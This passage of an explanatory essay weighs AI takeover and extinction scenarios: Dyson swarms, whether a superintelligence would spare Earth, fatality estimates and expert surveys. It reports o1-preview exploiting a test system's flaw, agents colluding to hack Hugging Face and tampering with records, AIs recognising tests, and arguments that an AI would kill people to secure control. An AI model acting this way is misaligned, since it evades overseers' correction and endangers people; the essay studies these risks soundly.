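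The formula is simple, but nobody knows how to calculate p. Engels and colleagues tested weaker AI models as overseers of stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a simulated escape. For one assumed gap in ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the game. They acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real oversight and that they had to instruct the models to be deceptive.

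LA-602 had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, but it could set an upper limit on the rate from the size of the nucleus. Researchers know of no similar limit on how well an AI system could deceive people or how hard it might try to escape. If they assumed the worst wherever they were ignorant, as LA-602 did, they would conclude that the system always escapes. An AI model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over, whereas nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

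Engineers estimate some risks without a single governing equation. Engels and colleagues cite an American standard that nuclear reactors should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers check such a target by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers could measure some components similarly, such as how often a monitoring system misses sabotage that testers have planted. But a hostile AI, unlike a faulty valve, might look for the weakest point in the safety system, so the result would be only as good as the testers' guesses about what such an AI would try.

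## Blocking the Sun, and whether a superintelligence would spare the Earth

An industry that moved into space would stop heating the Earth, but it could still block the Earth's sunlight. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times the power humanity uses. Industry would have to double about 44 times to use that much, which would take 44 years at one doubling a year and less than four years at one a month. Catching most of the light would require a Dyson swarm, a group of collectors that each follow their own orbit around the Sun, so none has to be as strong as a solid shell would.

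A swarm would endanger people only if its builders did not bother to leave the Earth some light. Motive matters in the other scenarios too, because a superintelligence able to boil the oceans or pave over farmland could also choose not to.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for a swarm is in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. The easier this is, the more puzzling it is that nobody has seen any aliens. In the most demanding case they recommend, the launches would use a swarm's entire output for six hours, hence the title. They call their method exploratory engineering, meaning that they work out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build, without predicting that anyone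 will build it.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines mine Mercury and launch the rock into space. Factories turn it into mirrors and solar collectors, which beam power back to the mines so they can launch more. The mines start with one square kilometre of solar panels. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that half the material is suitable for collectors, and that turning it into working collectors takes five years.

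A rough calculation shows why the swarm would grow so fast. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors receives about nine billion watts. If a third of that is usable, and a tenth of the usable power goes to lifting rock, the mines have 300 million watts for launches. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, so they can launch some 33 kilograms a second, or about five million tonnes in five years. Half of this rock makes roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors, at the planned four kilograms per square metre. If the collector area grew 670-fold six times in a row, it would be more than enough to enclose the Sun.

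By the paper's calculation, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Turning the last of the rock into collectors would take another five years, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years. These times are counted from when fully automated mines and factories exist, and the paper assumes only that AI and self-replicating machines will become available within the next few millennia.

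Heat could slow this schedule considerably. Pulling Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, as much as the Sun emits in 79 minutes. Doing it in four years would take an average of 1.4 × 10²² watts. If the launchers turned 1% of this power into heat on the ground, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 2,400 K to radiate it away, hot enough to melt iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the cooling of the planet's core as a worry but do not calculate its effect.

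But a swarm could block the Sun with far less material than a whole planet. The two researchers expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by struts. Iron film of that thickness around the whole Sun would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury, or a third as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. Armstrong says in *The far future of intelligent life across the universe* that a large asteroid might be enough with more advanced materials. The heat problem makes it doubtful that anyone could dismantle Mercury within decades, but it does not rule out building a swarm in that time.

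### What would happen to the Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares writes that life on Earth will freeze once an AI surrounds the Sun. But the Earth would freeze only if the swarm sent most of its waste heat elsewhere. If the swarm radiated that heat equally in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power as before, but as infrared instead of visible light. Plants would die either way, because they can't live on infrared, and people would starve unless they could grow food under lamps.

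A gap for sunlight would not be enough to spare the Earth. As a commenter points out under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of an essay by Yudkowsky on LessWrong, the Earth would then receive its usual sunlight and a similar amount of infrared from the swarm. The total would be well above the limit for a runaway greenhouse. The swarm would also need an infrared shield, or radiators that pointed away from the planet. A shield with ten times the area of the Earth's disc would have only about 30 billionths of the swarm's area.

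People would see the danger coming, but by then they could do little about it. If the collectors were evenly spread and doubled in number every year, they would go from blocking 1% of the Sun's light to blocking nearly all of it in just under seven years. At 1%, the swarm would already be capturing about 200 billion times as much power as humanity uses today.

Builders might also want the Earth's matter. The planet has 18 times the mass of Mercury, and the Sun gives off enough energy in about a week to pull the Earth apart. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) considers the Sun as a source of matter, since it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI that dismantled the Sun would eventually leave the Earth without natural sunlight.

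Soares adds that living things contain energy an AI could burn to speed up its work. But burning all living things would release about 10²³ joules by Freitas's figure, which the Sun emits in about a quarter of a millisecond. That energy could matter to an AI only in the early stages, before it had built much of a swarm.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development say a superintelligence would leave people alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would not spare the Earth's sunlight just because it had plenty more. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, which Arnault can easily spare but will not send you unless he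 wants to.

Yudkowsky then considers whether people could buy their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have taught that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

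Both countries gain, but the example depends on Sylvania keeping its land and its people staying alive. Freedonia might gain more by taking the land. People could have kept using horses after the car arrived, but a horse's work was often worth less than its feed. Similarly, a superintelligence would trade with humans only if they could use the sunlight to make something more valuable than the superintelligence could, which is unlikely.

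This is a good answer to the claim that the solar system's size alone will protect people. But it does not show that a superintelligence would deny people sunlight, and Yudkowsky says he is refuting only one bad argument. He notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 billion watts could keep everyone alive. An AI could supply that much even in a small solar system, but it would have no reason to do so in one of any size unless it cared about people.

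Several readers objected to the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given roughly $100 million to charity, a far larger share of his wealth than one part in two billion. Another suggested a different analogy, in which you start a company that makes $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and makes it huge, and you ask for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Many rich people would agree to that. This analogy is fairer in one respect, since humans would be asking to keep something they already have. But it assumes that the AI would feel something like sympathy or obligation, which is the point in dispute.

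### Would it want all the light?

The argument also needs at least one superintelligence that wants nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky says companies will select for ambitious AIs, because if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. Training an AI to solve hard problems also teaches it to persist. In one hacking test, the program that OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and made the copy print the answer.

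His more technical argument is that training might give an AI a hundred different goals, and if even one of them can always be satisfied slightly better with more energy, the AI has a reason to collect all the energy it can. Modest goals don't guarantee safety either, because the easiest way for an AI to reach them might be to build a more ambitious AI.

Training does not always produce this kind of ambition. A commenter cites HexHex, a program that learned the board game Hex by trying to maximise its chance of winning. Once it was sure to win, it did not try to finish quickly, and its developers found this hard to change. But a Hex program gains nothing from a bigger win, while an AI whose goal is to do as much computing as possible can always do more. How much an AI takes therefore depends on whether its goals can be fully satisfied, as well as on how capable it is.

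AI systems have become more persistent since the essay. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, discuss a case in which OpenAI's systems hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They treat it as reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, and debate whether such behavior would lead superintelligences to join forces and take over the world. Persistence in a test is evidence that an AI will break rules to reach a goal, but it is little evidence of whether that AI would want the Sun's energy.

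### How cheap it would be to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Soares in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* He estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. He thinks pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson swarm, but that an AI could avoid those too without giving up much.

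If sparing the Earth would take so few of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference could decide whether it does so. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wild animals, strangers and gods they don't believe in. Christiano therefore thinks the outcome depends on whether an AI would care a tiny amount, one way or the other. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, not 99%.

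Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He had written that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share human values in general. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but it might then replace people with an improved imitation, which he would not count as survival. A 2024 post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, called the exchange unresolved and asked for a more explicit debate.

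Greenblatt quantified the disagreement in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He estimates that sparing people would delay industrial growth by less than a year, probably less than a month, and would reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Even the delay of about eight years that a patient builder might face with yearly doublings would be short compared with the billions of years that stars will shine.

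Keeping people alive would take fewer resources than keeping the Earth intact, so an AI might preserve humanity but not the biosphere. An AI that cared slightly about humans might still boil the oceans and move the survivors into shelters. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs would take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total.

### What "slight" concern means

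Even a billionth of the resources a superintelligence could reach may be a lot. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies. A billionth of that is about four galaxies, or a trillion stars if they resemble the Milky Way. An AI that added up the value of everything it could build would spare the Earth only if it valued the Earth more than what it could make from those stars.

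A commenter under a copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than set aside 1% for apples. By this reasoning, a superintelligence with a weak preference for human survival would normally devote no resources to it.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a small share of one's wealth however large that wealth is. Few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, even if they care a great deal about the universe as a whole. Most people think it is wrong to take what others already have. An AI could have a similar attitude, in which case the number of stars it gave up would hardly matter.

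Which of them is right depends on how the AI's goals arise. If training produces a system that judges only the final arrangement of matter, the fruit argument applies and people probably die. If it produces a mixture of habits and principles learned partly from human writing, those might include respect for existing beings. Like any other goal, that respect could be lost when the AI designs its successors. One commenter thinks the respect would survive, because an AI with such principles would refuse to build a successor that violated them. This assumes the AI could control its successor's goals, which human developers can't yet do reliably.

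Even an AI that learned kindness from people might not be kind to people in general. The discussion under *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* includes the objection that a system trained to imitate people could behave like Buddha or like Stalin. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asks why an AI with a trace of human kindness would not also have some human cruelty, such as enjoyment of power or of an enemy's suffering. Such an AI might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

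### Trade, aliens and simulations

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them in exchange for something. One commenter argues that AI systems will arise within existing laws and property rights, and that even very unequal parties usually lose less by compromising than by fighting. Another answers that once AI systems produce everything, they would gain by agreeing among themselves to stop supporting humans. Legal rights would protect people while AI systems still needed human courts, customers or workers, but it is harder to see who would enforce those rights afterwards.

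An AI that expected to meet alien civilisations could also keep humans, or scans of their brains, to sell to any that cared about species like ours. Soares considers such a sale plausible but does not think it is what people mean when they ask why an AI would not leave them alone.

A stranger idea is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose humans who kept control of their own AI, perhaps in another part of a vast universe, simulate AIs that falsely believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that treat their captives well. An AI that has won a real conflict can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to treat its captives well.

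A commenter applies this to Yudkowsky's number, arguing that if the AI thinks there is much more than one chance in two billion that someone is testing whether it spares its creators, passing the test is worth giving up the sunlight. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt finds it plausible that we live in a simulation that aliens run to learn about other civilisations or to trade with them, although he is not sure "probably" has a clear meaning here.

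The weakness of this argument is that the AI has to guess what the watchers want. They might reward kindness to humans, but they might also reward speed, obedience, or something people have never thought of. Yudkowsky's remark about Arnault applies here too. If Arnault gave $77 to random causes, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts and probably never reach yours. Christiano's side needs a reason to think watchers would favour the survival of creators in particular. One possible reason is that every civilisation that builds a superintelligence has an interest in how such beings treat their creators.

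### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI that took over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He starts with a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might, for example, be impatient, be locked in an industrial race with other AIs, or never get round to such a minor task. He lowers this to 15% because some AIs would care much more than slightly. Multiplying the 85% chance of a motive by the 85% chance that it is enough gives a 72% chance that most people survive industrial growth. He raises that to 75% to allow for AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

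| Cause of death after an AI takeover | How many die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that most people die | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill or drastically alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The struggle for power, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

Altogether he estimates a 25% chance of extinction if AI takes over, and expects about half of all people to die on average.

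The result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader of the notes accepts much of the other reasoning but can't justify more than a 10 to 15% chance that the AI would care even slightly about people. The reader assigns only 1% to the AI's own preferences, reasoning that an AI successfully trained to care about people would probably not have taken over. Replacing 85% with 12% raises the chance that industrial growth kills most people from 25% to about 90%. No experiment has shown which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody has observed the settled preferences of an AI that no longer needs people.

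### Killing before the question arises

Sparing people could require a much larger sacrifice while the AI is still fighting for control. If killing everyone would raise its chance of victory by one percentage point, that increase would be worth 1% of everything it could ever own, ten million times the billionth that Greenblatt allows for sparing people later. An AI with only a slight concern for humans would then kill them, so there might be nobody left by the time it could spare people with little sacrifice.

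Christiano thinks conflict, especially among AI systems, is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. An AI that slowed down by even a few days could lose much of its share of the resources to a rival, as in a race between countries. A weak AI might also kill people to make a threat credible, or because it could not otherwise be sure of controlling them.

Soares expects less of this, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. But he also thinks killing people would be safer for the AI than watching them, because people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a serious rival. The researcher Carl Shulman, who agrees with nearly all of Christiano's comment, replies under Soares's post that the victor could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using a trivial share of its resources. His reply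 is convincing for an AI with a vast industry, but less so for one that has barely won and still has few computers and robots.

A similar disagreement followed Greenblatt's notes. One commenter thinks an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would be at risk from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and could remove these threats with an engineered virus once it had enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt replies that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, that mass killing might provoke a stronger response, and that an AI could build up power gradually instead. Others object that coup leaders want subjects to rule and countries to trade with, whereas an AI might need neither.

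The comparison with coups is weak for that reason, but the point about gradual control is stronger. An AI that people already trusted to run their factories, armies and governments could take over without a fight and would gain little from killing anyone. A struggle would be most dangerous if the AI were strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to be confident of winning. A very fast intelligence explosion might shorten the period when an AI is in that position, but it would also give people less time to prevent the takeover.

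### Losing control without dying

Writers on both sides of this debate accept that AI takeover and human extinction could each happen without the other. Soares does not rule out some people surviving in an asteroid-sized computer or an alien zoo. Greenblatt counts a takeover as extinction only if it leaves every human dead within 300 years. He would count people who agreed to become computer programs as alive, but not people whose brains the AI had rewired to approve of it.

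Humans who survived would depend entirely on the AI's goodwill. They might live comfortably on an intact Earth, or in shelters while machines dismantled the planet around them. Either way, they could no longer decide what happened to the rest of the solar system, and they could not stop the AI if it changed its mind about sparing them.

Greenblatt thinks the odds of extinction after a takeover should make little difference to what people do now. A takeover would probably make the future much worse even if nobody died, so preventing one is worthwhile whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. Christiano likewise finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable at either figure, and wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, not just survive.

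Shulman objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so to them near-certain death is far worse than a small, dependent future. He thinks it would be deceptive to tell them that a takeover means almost certain death if the evidence does not support it, just as climate activists should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

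## How seriously experts take these scenarios

Many AI researchers think there is a real chance that AI will cause human extinction, but they can think so without expecting boiling oceans or a darkened Sun. The dangers in the best-known expert documents are mostly engineered diseases, cyberattacks and loss of control. Surveys usually measure how likely respondents think a disaster is, not what they think would physically happen.

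### The dangers that leading documents name

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems might soon compress years of AI progress into months. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, one company's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million of them, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

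They model what happens after AI has taken over all AI research. If A is the quality of AI software, then

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and c is a constant. Progress keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β. Data from three fields of AI research give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

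The result is very uncertain. Progress accelerates only if the ratio of λ to β is above 1, and in two of the three fields the 90% range for that ratio extends below 1. The calculation also leaves out shortages of data and computing power. Computing power grew quickly over the period the data cover, so some of the progress the model attributes to researchers may have come from the extra computing power.

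Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion would bring biological attacks, cyberattacks and job losses before governments had prepared for them. They also worry that humans might lose the ability to oversee AI research, and that a state or company that got far ahead could escape every check on its power. Their most physical argument is that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

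The paper says that loss of control could "at the extreme" lead to extinction, but it does not describe how people would die and contains no planetary scenario. It mentions atom-by-atom manufacturing, the technology behind grey goo, only as a possible benefit.

This omission is weak evidence against planetary damage. Tom Davidson, one of the authors, also co-wrote the Forethought paper on the industrial explosion, so at least one of them had thought hard about very fast physical growth. The paper asks governments to act soon and concentrates on explosions that need only better software. But its authors also accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and new supply chains take time. That doubt applies more strongly to building an industry thousands of times larger than today's.

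The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, covers eight risks:

- scams and other criminal content
- manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on jobs
- loss of human autonomy

None of the eight is a planetary scenario. The report focuses on risks from the most capable current AI, so its authors had little reason to discuss scenarios such as Dyson swarms. They judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

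They considered only evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked Hugging Face. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident shows that AI systems can act together outside their limits, but people regained control.

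Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and that AI takeover is only one of the resulting problems. Its section on destructive technologies covers new bioweapons, much larger nuclear arsenals, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of tiny drones. The paper estimates that one deadly drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar.

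It also includes a planetary example, in which fusion plants produce half as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth and warm the planet by tens of degrees. That is roughly the heat at which Balbi and Lingam's moist greenhouse begins. But the paper presents this as an extreme illustration of environmental damage and gives no probability for it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from environmental harm by 2030 at more than 10%, even if people took practical steps to prevent it. But their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. The rating therefore doesn't support predictions that the Earth will become uninhabitable.

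### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

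The survey asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round, the average answer was 18% and the median was 10%, and about a quarter of those who answered put the chance at 25% or more. The median was 5% in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants and which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes as the largest survey of its kind.

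These figures cover other outcomes as well as extinction, so a researcher who expected AI to rule over a healthy and comfortable human population could still give a high number. The question also doesn't specify how people would die, so the same 10% could reflect fears of an engineered virus, an overheated planet or no particular cause.

The results also depend on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when all occupations could be automated, the forecast reached 50% only in 2098, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, and there is little reason to expect answers about extinction to be much more consistent.

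People who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond, but the sample probably has too few researchers from leading AI companies, who now publish less. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The survey measured opinion almost two years ago, before the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to this question from 241 AI models made by 33 developers. The researchers also asked each model for the most likely main cause, but offered only four broad categories, such as loss of control, none of which specifies a physical means of killing people. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement with human researchers is not independent evidence.

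The Forecasting Research Institute found much lower estimates in a forecasting tournament whose results it published in 2023. AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. The tournament had separate questions about nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the question about AI did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

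In a 2024 study, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated its risks for eight weeks. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm within 1,000 years, at 30% and 40% respectively. They apparently disagreed more about how soon AI would become dangerous than about whether it ever would.

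Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could reasonably support that because of cyberattacks or job losses, or because nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, without being confident in any of the numbers above.

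### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. By his account, senior researchers softened their language in public.

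Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a blunder or an attempt to promote Anthropic's products before it sold shares to the public. It is understandable that people suspected promotion, since a warning that a product could end the world also implies that it is powerful. But Hubinger's view was not new, and researchers with no shares to sell had said similar things for years.

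Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that week, wrote that if people built superintelligence without better ways to align it, he expected them to lose control permanently, and that most people could then die. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" that this loss of control could come very soon. The word "could" in his warning about deaths matters because he had previously thought an AI takeover had only about an even chance of killing billions.

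The nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a risk he considered absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members were overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that such fears exist inside the companies, but not how common they are.

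The public explanations of how AI might kill people mostly concern weapons and infrastructure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists biological and chemical weapons, a cyberattack that cripples essential services, and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs an AI-risk nonprofit, worries about people handing decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. Even Soares, who co-wrote the book that describes boiling oceans, talked to Scripps News about automated biology laboratories.

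### What p(doom) measures

The dispute made p(doom) widely known. The term means the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but people use it for different events and time periods.

| Source of estimate | Probability | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, median | 10% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None |
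| Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | None reported |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None reported |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
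| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | AI catastrophe | None reported |

The figures for Irving and Williams come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which takes Williams's figure from a news report. The length of the period makes a large difference. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 70% chance over three years is about 33% a year. Tegmark's 90% estimate of the Compton constant refers to loss of control, not extinction.

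Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is much smaller, also calls any figure a wild guess, but considers AI doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A guess can still be informative. Someone who says 20% would not be very surprised by a disaster, but doesn't regard one as inevitable. However, 20% from someone with no model of the danger should carry much less weight than 20% from an engineer who has tested thousands of similar machines.

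A survey could show which physical causes people fear only if it asked about each one separately and included an option for causes no one has imagined yet.

### Whether a scenario has to be specified

Critics often ask how extinction would happen. Scripps News compares warnings of extinction with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can check that his company SpaceX has no suitable vehicle or lander, and no base on Mars. Critics can't check a forecast of extinction in the same way if it includes no method.

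The physicist Michael Nielsen agrees that people should expect detailed arguments for a claimed threat. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein did not take a vague intuition about nuclear weapons to President Roosevelt. They explained which materials could sustain a chain reaction and why it would release so much energy. But Nielsen sees three obstacles to making a similar argument about superintelligence:

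- If people can describe a method in detail, discovering it did not take superhuman intelligence.
- A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, so the prediction never comes true.
- The clearest proof would be a detailed plan for killing everyone, which responsible people hesitate to work out or publish.

These obstacles explain why a real danger might lack a convincing scenario, but a nonexistent danger would lack one too. Some scientists have also overcome these obstacles. The warning about mirror bacteria and the RAND study both examined specific dangers in detail without providing complete instructions.

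Nielsen worries more broadly that science will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. The danger would be much the same whether an AI used such a recipe itself or gave it to a murderous person. He thinks such recipes probably exist and that superintelligence would help people find them sooner. To warn against relying on present knowledge, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry but was sure the atomic bomb would never go off.

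Leahy's mistake shows that an expert can miss a real possibility, but not which of today's unlikely ideas will work. Nielsen finds a cheap recipe for a large black hole implausible, though he considers something like grey goo plausible. He says something like it has already happened twice, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. But early life had no biosphere to consume, and oxygen took many millions of years to build up, so neither case resembles a machine that consumes the biosphere within days.

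People who defend warnings of catastrophe that don't specify a mechanism often use chess as an analogy. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat them without being able to predict the moves. The analogy is useful but limited, because the beginner also knows the rules and that both players start with the same pieces. Even the best player can't checkmate anyone with only a king. A superintelligence would likewise need enough energy, equipment or human help to cause a catastrophe, and people can often estimate how much.

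Another reason not to demand too much detail is that adding a condition to a prediction can never make it more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of AI takeover, a 25% chance that everyone dies if it happens, and a 10% chance that waste heat is the cause if they do die. The chance that AI takes over and everyone dies is then 5%, and the chance that this happens through waste heat is 0.5%. Showing that the heat scenario is unlikely therefore removes only a small part of the 5%.

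People often make the opposite mistake and find a detailed story more believable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who read about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break rated that scenario as more likely than others rated a break alone. Vivid accounts of boiling seas or flesh-eating machines may have a similar effect on readers, including those who already fear AI.

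A long list of possible methods can also mislead. If an AI could try ten independent methods, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 40%. But if it could try them only after an AI takeover, and a takeover was only 20% likely, the total would fall to about 8%. Several of the planetary scenarios share requirements like this, especially an enormous automated industry and AI systems that don't care whether people live. Adding more scenarios isn't evidence that either requirement will be met.

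Superintelligence would also have limits that people can identify now. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. Parts of the brain can also behave chaotically, so even a superintelligence might not be able to predict exactly how a particular person would respond to a lie. A plan that depended on a long chain of such predictions would probably fail.

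Chaos makes perfect foresight impossible, but it does not make people safe from an AI that can keep correcting its mistakes. Such an AI could avoid many of these limits by watching what happened and adjusting its plan, much as a sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next month's winds. Many averages also remain predictable in chaotic systems, which is why scientists can estimate the effect of extra heat on the climate without knowing the weather on any given day.

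The argument that nobody can predict a superintelligence's methods supports a general warning about extinction better than it supports any specific planetary scenario. If nobody can predict which weapon the AI would choose, nobody can be confident that it would choose grey goo. A forecast of overheating depends less on the AI's cleverness, because machines that use enough energy on Earth will heat it whatever they are doing. Anyone who makes that forecast still has to explain why industry would grow so large and why its owners would keep it on Earth.

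## These scenarios and the harms AI does now

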